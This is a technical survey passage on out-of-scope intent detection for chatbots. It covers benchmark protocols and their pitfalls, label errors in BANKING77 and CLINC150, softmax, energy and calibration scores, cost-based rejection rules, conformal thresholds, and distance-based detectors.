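Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, used a variant of the protocol for IBM's assistant platform. For datasets without OOS examples, they chose intents covering about a quarter of the training data, relabelled them as OOS, and kept their examples in training. This suits a business that already knows which unsupported topics its customers raise, but it no longer tests how a system handles unfamiliar requests.

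Accuracy can also be misleading when most intents are hidden. BANKING77's test set has 3,080 queries, 40 for each intent. With 19 of the 77 intents known, the other 58 supply 2,320 of those queries, so a program that rejects every query has an accuracy of 75.3%. Zhang, Xu and Lin reported 78.85% for ADB, their learned-radius method, which is 35 points above the 43.67% for a plain softmax threshold but less than 4 points above rejecting everything. DOC and OpenMax scored 56.99% and 49.94%, both lower than rejecting everything.

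The table sets their results beside those of a program that always rejects, whose scores follow from the test counts. All figures are percentages.

| Known intents | Always reject: accuracy | Always reject: OOS F1 | Softmax: accuracy | Softmax: OOS F1 | ADB: accuracy | ADB: OOS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 77 | 75.3 | 85.9 | 43.7 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 84.6 |
| 38 of 77 | 50.6 | 67.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
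| 58 of 77 | 24.7 | 39.6 | 75.9 | 39.2 | 81.1 | 66.5 |

With 19 known intents, rejecting every request even gives a higher OOS F1 than ADB. Macro F1 shows that this is useless, because a program that never predicts a known intent scores zero on 19 of the 20 classes. Its macro F1 is 4.3%, against 71.6% for ADB. In every row, the softmax threshold has a lower OOS F1 than always rejecting, but Zhang, Xu and Lin did not tune it, so some of ADB's lead over it comes from a poor setting.

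The changing share of OOS queries also makes the rows hard to compare. As more intents become known, ADB's OOS F1 falls from 84.6% to 66.5%, but the score for rejecting every query falls by 46 points because there are fewer OOS queries to find. ADB therefore improves relative to that baseline, so its lower F1 doesn't necessarily mean that rejection gets harder.

CLINC150 has the same problem in this protocol. The test set that Zhang, Xu and Lin used has 5,700 queries, which must include all 1,200 original OOS queries as well as those from the hidden intents. With a quarter of the intents known, about 80% of the test queries are OOS, so labeling every query OOS would give about 80% accuracy. ADB exceeds that with 87.6%, but DOC (75.0%) and OpenMax (68.5%) fall below it.

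Results also depend on which intents the researchers hide. Gangal and colleagues applied the protocol to SNIPS, a dataset with seven intents, and averaged over five random choices of hidden intents. Their softmax baseline had a mean F1 of 81.6% with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. The best method they tried scored only 3.9 points higher.

The same detectors ranked differently on ROSTD. One detector used the top softmax probability. Another used a language model trained on in-scope sentences to score how probable a sentence was, regardless of its intent. The figures are AUROC percentages.

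| Detector | SNIPS, hidden intents | ROSTD, written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Sentence probability | 81.7 | 95.4 |

A plausible reason is that ROSTD's OOS sentences contain subjects and words that are rare in requests about alarms and weather, so a model of those requests assigns them low probability. Such a model may not assign low probability to requests with a hidden SNIPS intent. But the kind of OOS request can't explain the whole reversal. ROSTD's known intents differ greatly in size, and Gangal and colleagues also tested a score that compares the classifier's probabilities with a reference distribution. When they replaced a uniform reference with the actual frequencies of the intents, AUROC on ROSTD rose from 76.9% to 95.8%. Much of the softmax detector's poor performance on ROSTD therefore seems to come from unbalanced training data.

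### Borrowing a separate corpus

Work on images often trains a classifier on one dataset and uses a different dataset as the unknown class. Doing the same with text supplies thousands of test sentences at no cost, but the new sentences differ in source as well as intent. BANKING77's queries average 12 words and CLINC150's about eight, so a detector trained on one could reject many queries from the other on length alone. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that a model may learn little from this kind of contrast. BERT was trained on 14,750 encyclopedia sentences along with 250 real OOS queries, and still rejected only 40.4% of the OOS requests in the test.

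A request taken from another dataset may still be in scope. In *Redwood*, Larson and Leach (2022) reviewed the intents of 13 datasets for "collisions", where intents in different datasets cover much the same requests. They found 285 colliding pairs, of which 158 involved CLINC150 and 25 involved BANKING77. Both of these datasets, for example, have an intent for exchange rates and another for changing a customer's name.

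Larson and Leach studied what happens when developers merge datasets, and one of their experiments shows how closely intents from different datasets can overlap. A BERT classifier trained on CLINC150 labelled every test query for the weather intent correctly. They then added the weather intent from another dataset, HWU64, as a 151st class and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the original weather queries fell to 60%, because the classifier now split them between two labels for the same intent. If a benchmark used all of HWU64 as out-of-scope data for a CLINC150 classifier, it would count correctly labelled weather queries as false acceptances.

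### Requests from live systems

*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) takes its test data from three chatbots that the company Haptik ran for a mattress shop (SOFMattress), a seller of fitness supplements (Curekart) and an online gaming business (Powerplay11). The data consist of the first messages that the chatbots received from users over 15 days. Domain experts had written the training examples after studying past queries, but wrote no out-of-scope ones because the range of possibilities is endless.

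These requests show what people actually ask a shop's chatbot when they misjudge what it can do. Most of the published OOS examples concern the business itself, such as whether a diabetic can take a supplement. Some depend on events no one planned for. All four commercial platforms in the study classified "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" as a request to check whether the shop delivers to a postcode.

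The in-scope requests were hard too. Arora and colleagues lowered the rejection threshold to 0.1 so that the systems rejected almost nothing, but the best in-scope accuracy was still 73.5% for the mattress shop, 84.0% for supplements and 66.5% for gaming. The same kinds of systems had scored above 90% on CLINC150. They misclassified the misspelt question "Trail option are there", about a 100-night trial, under intents about payment. When the team removed training examples that closely paraphrased others, in-scope accuracy fell by up to 22%.

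Even in live data, however, what counts as OOS depends on how the queries are labelled. Annotators agreed on only 75.8% of the mattress queries, 80.0% of the supplement queries and 73.4% of the gaming ones. Arora and colleagues blamed unclear definitions of the intents, some of which overlapped even after the team had merged the most similar ones. They also labelled every query in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as OOS. A request for the price of a mattress would therefore count as OOS if it mixed two languages, even though the chatbot supports that intent.

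Other logged collections belong to the companies that made them. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) used three internal sets of shopping queries, two from a deployed assistant and one from a question-and-answer forum. Zaera and colleagues labelled 6,492 utterances from their deployed system with 42 intents. In the version that sent every utterance to a language model, training the model for the task raised OOS recall on this set from 40% to 70%, but about half of the trained model's rejections were still wrong.

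In conversations, some requests are OOS only because of what came before them. Chen and Yu (2021), in *GOLD*, adapted two dialogue datasets to test this. In SM Calendar Flow, they used "Fence" labels, which mark where a user strays too far from what the system can discuss. In STAR, they counted both ambiguous and out-of-scope turns, because the system can't proceed in either case, so recall on STAR covers both kinds. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* assigns the OOS label to irrelevant intents and also to those that are rare in its corpus.

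The share of OOS requests varies enormously between these test sets.

| Test set | In scope | OOS | OOS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, Chen and Yu's version | 2,708 | 168 | 6% |
| SM Calendar Flow, Chen and Yu's version | 3,227 | 239 | 7% |
| ROSTD, Chen and Yu's version | 8,621 | 937 | 10% |
| CLINC150, original test set | 4,500 | 1,000 | 18% |
| SOFMattress | 231 | 166 | 42% |
| Curekart | 452 | 539 | 54% |
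| Powerplay11 | 275 | 708 | 72% |
| BANKING77, 19 intents known | 760 | 2,320 | 75% |

The share of out-of-scope (OOS) requests can differ between versions of the same dataset. Qian and colleagues relabelled the reminder requests in ROSTD as OOS and kept more of the written OOS sentences for testing, which brought the OOS share to 43%.

High out-of-scope shares in live data reflect real traffic, but they can make accuracy misleading, just as hidden intents can. Arora and colleagues reported a best accuracy in the low 70s on all three HINT3 sets, but a system that rejected every request would score 72% on Powerplay11. They also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero for a system that always gives the same answer. Their best systems scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so they did better than a constant answer, which accuracy alone would not show.

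Comparisons on Powerplay11 are still awkward. A two-step method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* rejected 95.0% of the dataset's OOS queries but handled only 41.1% of the in-scope ones correctly. Zaera and colleagues' system rejected 74.8% of the OOS queries and handled 55.7% of the in-scope ones correctly, yet had the lower F1. They argued that the high share of OOS queries favored a method that rejects too readily to be of much practical use. That is a fair complaint, but at HINT3's published proportions their own system's overall accuracy is about 69%, slightly below what rejecting every query would achieve.

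### Wrong and overlapping labels

Casanueva and colleagues acknowledged that some of BANKING77's intents partially overlap. Ying and Thomas (2022) investigated the extent of the problem in *Label Errors in BANKING77* after their own classifier performed worse than expected. They searched the 10,003 training utterances in two ways. Confident learning, which looks for labels that conflict with the predictions of a classifier trained on the other examples, flagged 965. A search for pairs of very similar utterances with different labels flagged 590. Together they flagged 1,428 utterances (14%), of which only 127 were flagged by both methods.

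Some of the labels are plainly wrong. For example, "how many days processing new card?" is labeled as a question about contactless payments that don't work. Other labels separate intents that no one could reliably tell apart. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labeled "card arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labeled "card delivery estimate".

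The 14% are suspected errors, since Ying and Thomas did not check all of them by hand. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had crowd workers review labels that confident learning had flagged in ten other datasets, and the workers confirmed 51% as errors. At that rate, about 490 of the 965 would be wrong, or 5% of BANKING77's training set. But automatic methods also miss errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a full review of 40,000 scanned pages. The review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages, while confident learning estimated an error rate between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model. The true figure for BANKING77 could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

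Ying and Thomas also found that accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4% when they removed the flagged utterances. This is weak evidence that the labels were wrong, because they removed the utterances from the test data as well as the training data. Confident learning flags examples that a classifier fits poorly, so deleting them would raise the score even if every label were right.

Overlapping intents are a particular problem when a benchmark hides some of them. Suppose "card arrival" is known and "card delivery estimate" is hidden. A detector must then accept one question about how long a card takes to come and reject another that means the same thing. No detector can learn that boundary from the known intents, because it exists only in the labels. Some of the apparent difficulty of near OOS requests in BANKING77 must come from pairs like this, but measuring how much would require checking the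 test queries by hand.

There is less evidence about CLINC150. In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) came across errors while testing a method for sorting text into categories. Language models drew up the categories from CLINC150's 5,500 test queries without seeing the labels, and another model then assigned each query to a category or to "out of scope". It labelled 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries correctly and wrongly rejected only 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. Its 89.1% recall on out-of-scope queries is far better than BERT's 52.3% in 2019, but the categories had been drawn up from the same pool of queries, which an ordinary detector can't do.

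Some of the disagreements were mistakes in the dataset. The request "give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled OOS, although CLINC150 has a weather intent. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as requests to change a PIN. Three messages about a lost school report card, including "my report card was lost help!", are labeled as reports of a lost bank card. These three seem to come from a worker who misread "report lost card". Larson and colleagues collected such mistakes as OOS data when they noticed them.

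Löwe and Silcock weren't auditing the dataset, so their examples don't give an error rate. Still, label errors matter more as systems improve. A few mislabelled queries hardly affect the score of a detector that misses half of the OOS requests, but they could account for a noticeable part of the 109 that this detector missed.

### Newer datasets

Datasets published in 2026 avoid some of these faults but do not correct the older datasets. *From Synthetic to Native* (2026) presents about 30,000 customer-service queries in several languages, taken from a logistics business's logs. Its builders revised the intents to make them easier to tell apart, and annotators agreed on 95% of the queries that two of them labelled. Part of the improvement over HINT3 may come from having fewer intents, with 17 detailed ones compared with 59 in HINT3's Powerplay11 dataset. The builders also deleted utterances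 without a clear intent, which removed some of the material needed to test whether a classifier rejects out-of-scope requests.

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) introduces 8,514 entries from voice assistants, smart-home devices and other deployed agents. Only one person labelled them, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators to show whether the intents overlap.

The older datasets remain in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) tests its detector on CLINC150, BANKING77 and StackOverflow, and makes new training, validation and test splits of each. In CLINC150, Larson and colleagues had kept all of a worker's in-scope queries in the same split so that near copies wouldn't appear in both training and test data. A random new split would undo that precaution and make the known intents look easier to classify than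 they are. A similar concern is that language models may have been trained on the public test queries.

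## Confidence scores and rejection thresholds

The OOS detectors that need the least extra computation score a request from the logits that the intent classifier already computes. Developers can add one without retraining the classifier, which helps explain why the softmax threshold is a baseline in so many of the experiments above.

### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a standard baseline:

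$$s(x) = \max_i p_i$$

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) treats a classifier's highest class probability as an unreliable measure of confidence but a useful score for ranking inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits labelled random noise with an average confidence of 91%, but correct predictions tended to get even higher probabilities. When the score was used to separate known from unknown subjects, its AUROC was 95% on Reuters news stories with 40 of 52 subjects known, but only 75% on newsgroup posts with 15 of 20 newsgroups known.

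Entropy uses the whole distribution instead of its largest entry:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one intent has all the probability, and log *K* when all *K* intents are equally likely. The distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. In practice, entropy and maximum probability behave similarly as scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence from a uniform distribution, which equals log *K* minus the entropy, and its results closely tracked those of the maximum probability.

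Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant *T* before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution, and a *T* below 1 sharpens it. The predicted intent stays the same, but the ranking of requests by confidence can change. For example, two requests with logits of (0, −1, −10) and (0, −2, −2) have top probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 5 these become 0.51 and 0.43, so the second request now has the lower confidence.

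None of these scores can recover the overall level of the logits, because softmax discards it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the level by using the energy

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

usually with *T* = 1. Low energy suggests a familiar input, so the detector rejects a request whose energy is too high. Two invented sets of logits show the difference.

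| Score | Logits (10, 8, 1) | Logits (2, 0, −7) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Energy | −10.1 | −2.1 |

The second set is the first with 8 subtracted from every logit, which changes only the energy.

Switching from softmax to energy scores cut the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0% across six sets of unknown images. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports that energy also separates OOS intents better than softmax, although some OOS requests still pass the threshold.

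The level of the logits is an imperfect guide to how familiar an input is. Adding the same number to all the logits of a training example leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so training does not directly fix their level. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of familiar inputs by pushing up the logit of the correct class. But a threshold on energy does not bound the region that the classifier accepts. Multiplying the embedding of the question about rain in Leeds by ten, as before, lowers its energy from −1.5 to −10.0, which makes the question look more like a supported request.

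### What calibration can fix

Temperature scaling was originally a remedy for poor calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the problem with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin *B<sub>m</sub>* by its size:

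$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

The temperature *T* was chosen to maximize the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out examples. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.0% to 4.1%.

Intent classifiers differ greatly in calibration, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another. The classifier in *Voyag* (2026), which handles commands to a car, was right 98.9% of the time with an average confidence of 94.6%, so a threshold on its confidence would lead to slightly too many clarifying questions. Among the 41 language models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the worst had an expected calibration error of 76.8%. Instruction tuning reduced this error from 17.3% to 6.6% in one 7-billion-parameter model, but made calibration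 worse in five of eight such comparisons. *DROID* (2025) calls softmax thresholds brittle for this reason.

Better calibration does not necessarily improve out-of-scope detection. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and later inputs come from the same distribution, but an intent classifier's held-out examples are usually all in scope.

Fitting the temperature *T* to held-out examples can make rejection worse. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that if a classifier makes no mistakes on those examples, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero. The top probability then approaches 1 for every request without an exact tie for the highest score, including out-of-scope requests, so the threshold rejects almost nothing. A small assistant with a few dozen held-out examples could easily classify them all correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest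 keeping the temperature at or above 1 in such cases.

### Chow's rule and the missing class

A threshold should reflect what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong action costs *w*, a rejection costs *c*, and a correct action costs nothing. If the top intent is correct with probability *p*, the expected cost of acting is *w*(1 − *p*). The system should reject when that exceeds *c*, which means when

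$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{w}$$

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), sets the confidence threshold by how much worse a wrong action is than an unnecessary fallback. If reading out a balance the user didn't ask for is twice as bad as a fallback, the threshold is 0.5. If making an unwanted transfer is ten times as bad as a fallback, the threshold is 0.9. The same assistant may therefore need different thresholds for different intents.

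The rule requires the probability that the top intent is correct, but softmax gives this probability assuming the request is in scope. If *u* is the probability that a given request is OOS, the chance that the top intent is correct is (1 − *u*) times its softmax probability. The classifier's output does not include an estimate of *u*. Softmax gave the balance intent a probability of 0.94 for the surfboard question. If nine in ten such questions are OOS, the corrected probability is 0.094. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would read out the balance using the softmax probability but reject the request using the corrected one.

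Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. If a request fits three known intents equally well, softmax assigns each one third, whether the chance that the request is OOS is 1% or 99%. Any softmax threshold therefore treats the two cases the same, although the best decisions differ. Thresholding the largest logit can also fail, because it too lacks information about the OOS requests.

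Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule that includes the missing class. It rejects a request *x* when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > \varepsilon_1$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the expected loss from acting on the request if it is in scope. When every wrong intent has a loss of 1, *r*(*x*) is one minus the highest intent probability. *π* is the share of OOS requests in the traffic, and *g*(*x*) is how many times more likely the request is among OOS requests than among in-scope ones. *ε*<sub>1</sub> is the loss from rejecting an in-scope request, *ε*<sub>2</sub> from accepting an OOS one, and *ε*<sub>3</sub> from rejecting an OOS one. With no OOS traffic, the middle term disappears and leaves Chow's rule.

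With costs of 0.3, 1 and 0, Chow's rule accepts the surfboard question because its *r* is 0.06. With the same costs, the full rule rejects it when *g* is above 4.6 if 5% of the traffic is OOS, or above 0.96 if 20% is. But a classifier trained only on in-scope examples cannot estimate *g* directly, and its developers may not know *π* either.

The two terms correspond to the two kinds of rejection described in a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs that could belong to several classes, and novelty rejection is for inputs unlike the training data. "Sort out my savings" has a high *r* because it could mean two things, while the surfboard question has a low *r* and should have a high *g*. A softmax threshold is better suited to ambiguity rejection.

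False rejections also occur when intents overlap. Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to talk to an assistant about a retirement account. The classifier may split the probability between an intent for reaching a human agent and one for retirement accounts, and the low top probability then makes a valid request look out of scope.

Their own system for IBM lowers the classifier's confidence as a request gets farther from the training examples. Across their benchmark datasets, it rejected 79.3% of OOS requests, compared with 65.2% for a threshold on confidence alone, at about the same in-scope accuracy. But it also used labelled OOS examples, which the plain classifier did not, so the distance adjustment may not account for all of the gain.

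### Choosing a threshold

Developers with labelled OOS examples can try many thresholds on a validation set and keep the one with the lowest weighted error or the highest F1. The choice then depends on the share of OOS requests in that set, which was 3% in the validation data of Larson and colleagues, and on which OOS requests it contains. For example, a threshold chosen to reject questions about the weather may let through most questions about savings rates.

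Without OOS examples, developers can set the threshold using the scores of in-scope requests alone. Liu and colleagues set the energy threshold so that the detector accepts a high fraction of in-scope inputs, such as 95%. A 95% target keeps the false rejection rate at about 5%, but OOS recall remains unknown until users send OOS requests.

IBM's platform, which had more than 10,000 customers and over 100,000 deployed models, had a default rejection threshold of 0.2 on the final confidence. Qian and colleagues write that only a small fraction of chatbot designers try to tune it. Confidences in that system do not sum to 1 across intents, so its threshold is not comparable with a softmax threshold of 0.2.

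A request that doesn't meet the threshold can go to a language model instead of the fallback, as in the system of Zaera and colleagues.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 (5%) are out of scope. If its detector rejects 85% of the out-of-scope requests and 5% of the 9,500 in-scope ones, it rejects 425 out-of-scope requests and 475 in-scope ones. Only 425 of the 900 rejections (47%) are correct.

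For an OOS share *π*, recall *R* and false rejection rate *F*, the precision of the rejections is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies the same detector to different traffic.

| OOS share | OOS requests rejected | In-scope requests rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 425 | 475 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 400 | 81% |
| 42% | 3,570 | 290 | 92% |

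The last row has the same OOS share as HINT3's mattress-shop data. If a team measured precision on such data and then deployed the detector where only 5% of requests were OOS, about half of the detector's rejections would be wrong. Reaching 80% precision there at the same recall would require cutting the false rejection rate from 5% to 1.1%.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. At a 5% OOS share, it prevents 425 false acceptances but causes 475 false rejections, so it reduces total harm if a false acceptance is more than 1.12 times as bad as a false rejection. At a 1% share, a false acceptance must be more than 5.8 times as bad. That might easily be true for an assistant that moves money, but not for one that recommends recipes. But an abrupt refusal is a poor response when more than half of the people who receive it asked for something the assistant supports.

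### A guaranteed limit on false rejection

A threshold that accepted 95% of past in-scope requests may accept a smaller share of future ones, especially if the sample was small. Split conformal calibration accounts for this by holding out some in-scope examples when the detector is built, computing their out-of-scope scores, and using the ranking of those scores to set the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold can be the fifth-highest score. A new in-scope request brings the total to 100 scores. If its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has at most a 5% chance of landing above the threshold. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, even for a poor score.

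It does require exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new request are equally likely to appear in any order. A new product, a change in the app's wording or an influx of younger customers could break that condition. The limit also applies only to the average over all in-scope requests. If reports of lost cards made up 5% of in-scope traffic, the detector could reject every one of them and still stay within a 5% limit.

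Den Hengst and Altmeyer (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, used conformal calibration to build clarifying questions. Their method offers the user a short list of intents that includes the right one with a chosen probability. That guarantee can't cover an out-of-scope request, because no intent on the list is right, so they propose adding out-of-scope detection to the method.

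Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, applied the idea to rejection by language-model services. Their detector decides whether to reject a request before the language model writes anything, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word). For each layer, Li and colleagues took the vector *h* of the last token and trained a linear readout to separate in-scope examples from OOS ones:

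$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

They kept the layer whose readout had the highest AUROC on a second set of OOS examples, because the layer that separates requests best may not be the last one. They then set the threshold from *M* in-scope calibration examples. For a chosen limit *ε*, usually 5%, the probability of falsely rejecting a new in-scope request is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

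A sequential test checks whether a stream of requests contains more rejections than in-scope traffic should produce. The test starts with a value of 1 and updates it after each request. With the default settings and a 5% bound on the in-scope rejection rate, each rejection multiplies the value by 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. If the true rejection rate is 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the probability that the value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long an operator watches. Three rejections at the start bring the value to 216, which is enough to conclude that the stream is unusual.

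The test applies to the whole stream and does not identify which requests are OOS. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each stream contained only one kind of request, either the kind under test or ordinary in-scope text. In the base-rate example above, the detector rejects 9% of mixed traffic. With the default settings, the value tends to grow only when the rejection rate exceeds about 15%, so the test would usually miss the 5% share of OOS requests in that example. A setting designed for smaller changes would be more sensitive to it.

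Without exchangeability, a detector can reject far more in-scope requests than intended. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 BANKING77 requests without changing their intents, so the paraphrases were still in scope. The linear readout rejected 13% of them at a threshold meant to reject about 5%. A detector using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the training data, rejected all of them. Both rejected only 5% or 6% of new examples from the same source as the calibration data.

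### How SCOPE compares with simpler scores

Li and colleagues compared the linear readout with other detectors on the language model Llama 2 7B. Out-of-scope requests are the positive class for FPR@95 here. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | CLINC150 banking: AUROC | FPR@95 | CLINC150 travel: AUROC | FPR@95 | BANKING77: AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.0 | 50.0 | 91.2 | 41.0 | 46.8 | 97.0 |
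| Energy | 88.7 | 56.0 | 92.0 | 48.5 | 41.8 | 99.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.9 | 96.3 | 86.1 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 82.6 |
| SCOPE linear readout | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 18.2 |

The readout's advantage is very large, but unlike the other methods, it was trained on OOS examples. Li and colleagues split all 77 BANKING77 intents into 38 in-scope and 39 OOS intents, so those examples must have come from the same 39 intents as the OOS test requests. The sentences were different, but the readout had already learned what requests from those intents look like. The softmax and energy scores needed no such training, and the Mahalanobis detector used statistics of in-scope data.

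The BANKING77 comparison therefore shows that a linear readout can learn to recognize particular unsupported intents from labelled examples, but not that it would recognize an intent nobody had anticipated. The simpler scores were also at a disadvantage because they came from an unmodified language model. A classifier trained on the intents might have produced more useful scores.

In a second analysis in the same paper, the linear readout does much worse on BANKING77. Its AUROC is 45%, slightly worse than guessing, and it rejects only 4% of the OOS requests. Li and colleagues attribute this to how similar the intents are, but that does not explain the 95.8% in the main comparison. The readout may have been trained on different OOS examples, although nothing in the description of the split suggests this. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 95.8% is weak evidence that the readout can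 detect near OOS requests.

The conformal guarantee holds in either case because it limits only false rejection, regardless of OOS recall. A detector that ignored the text and rejected 5% of requests at random would satisfy it. A good AUROC doesn't ensure good recall at the calibrated threshold either. When Li and colleagues treated newsgroup posts as in scope and sentence pairs from a reasoning dataset as OOS, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84% but rejected none of the OOS examples.

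## Distances and learned boundaries around known intents

The confidence scores above come from a classifier's final layer, which scores every point in the embedding space, however far it lies from the training data. Distance methods instead use the embedding itself, and reject a request that lies too far from the training utterances of every known intent. The region they accept is therefore bounded, which limits open space risk. These methods differ in how they measure distance, and each measure suits intents whose embeddings form a particular shape.

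### Four measures of distance

The simplest measure is the distance to an intent's centre, or centroid. If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of training embeddings for intent *k*, the centroid and its distance from a new embedding *z* are

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{z_i \in S_k} z_i, \qquad d_k(z) = \lVert z - c_k \rVert$$

The detector rejects a request if the nearest centroid is farther away than a threshold. A single threshold treats every intent as a sphere of the same size. But customers have only a few ways to ask for a balance, while complaints about failed payments vary much more. A threshold wide enough for the complaints will accept OOS requests near the balance intent.

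Mahalanobis distance allows for clouds that are longer in some directions than in others:

$$d_k(z) = \sqrt{(z - c_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - c_k)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose embeddings had two independent features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A request 3 units from the centre along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, and one 3 units away along the second has a distance of 6.

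This measure assumes that each intent's embeddings roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, and it needs a good estimate of Σ. For 768-dimensional embeddings, Σ has 295,296 distinct entries, while the usual CLINC150 training set has 100 utterances per intent. A matrix estimated from so few utterances can't be inverted. Detectors therefore often use one matrix for all intents, which assumes that every intent's embeddings vary in the same way, or keep only the variance of each feature.

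Nearest-neighbour distance does without centres. It is the distance from *z* to its *n*-th closest training embedding *z*<sub>(*n*)</sub>:

$$s(z) = \lVert z - z_{(n)} \rVert$$

An intent can now be curved or split into several clumps. A single threshold still assumes that training utterances are about equally dense everywhere.

The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around a request with the density around its neighbours. Let *N*(*z*) be the *n* nearest training embeddings and *D*(*o*) the distance from a neighbour *o* to its own *n*-th neighbour. The density *ρ* and the factor are

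$$\rho(z) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{o \in N(z)} \max\{D(o), \lVert z - o \rVert\} \right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{o \in N(z)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(z)}$$

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means that the area around a request is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours, and a much higher value marks the request as an outlier. If training utterances are 0.1 apart in an intent with similar wording and 1 apart in an intent with varied wording, a request 0.5 from its nearest neighbours in either case gets an LOF of about 5 near the first intent and about 1 near the second.

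Both neighbour methods must store the training embeddings, which means 15,000 vectors for CLINC150 instead of 150 centroids. Searching them still takes little compute compared with running BERT. A shortage of examples is a bigger problem, because density is estimated from nearby examples.

### Tightening the clusters first

All these measures work better when each intent forms a compact cluster with empty space around it. Ordinary softmax training rewards only a high score for the correct intent relative to the others, and an embedding can achieve this while lying far from other embeddings of the same intent.

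Lin and Xu's DeepUnk, from 2019, trains the encoder with a margin loss before applying LOF. The loss for an utterance with intent *y* is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector for intent *j*, *s* is a scale and *m* is the margin. Take an utterance with a cosine of 0.8 for the correct intent and 0.6 for one rival. With a scale of 30 and no margin, the correct intent gets a probability of 0.998 and training has almost nothing left to fix. With a margin of 0.35, the probability inside the loss drops to 0.01, so training keeps pulling the utterance towards its own intent.

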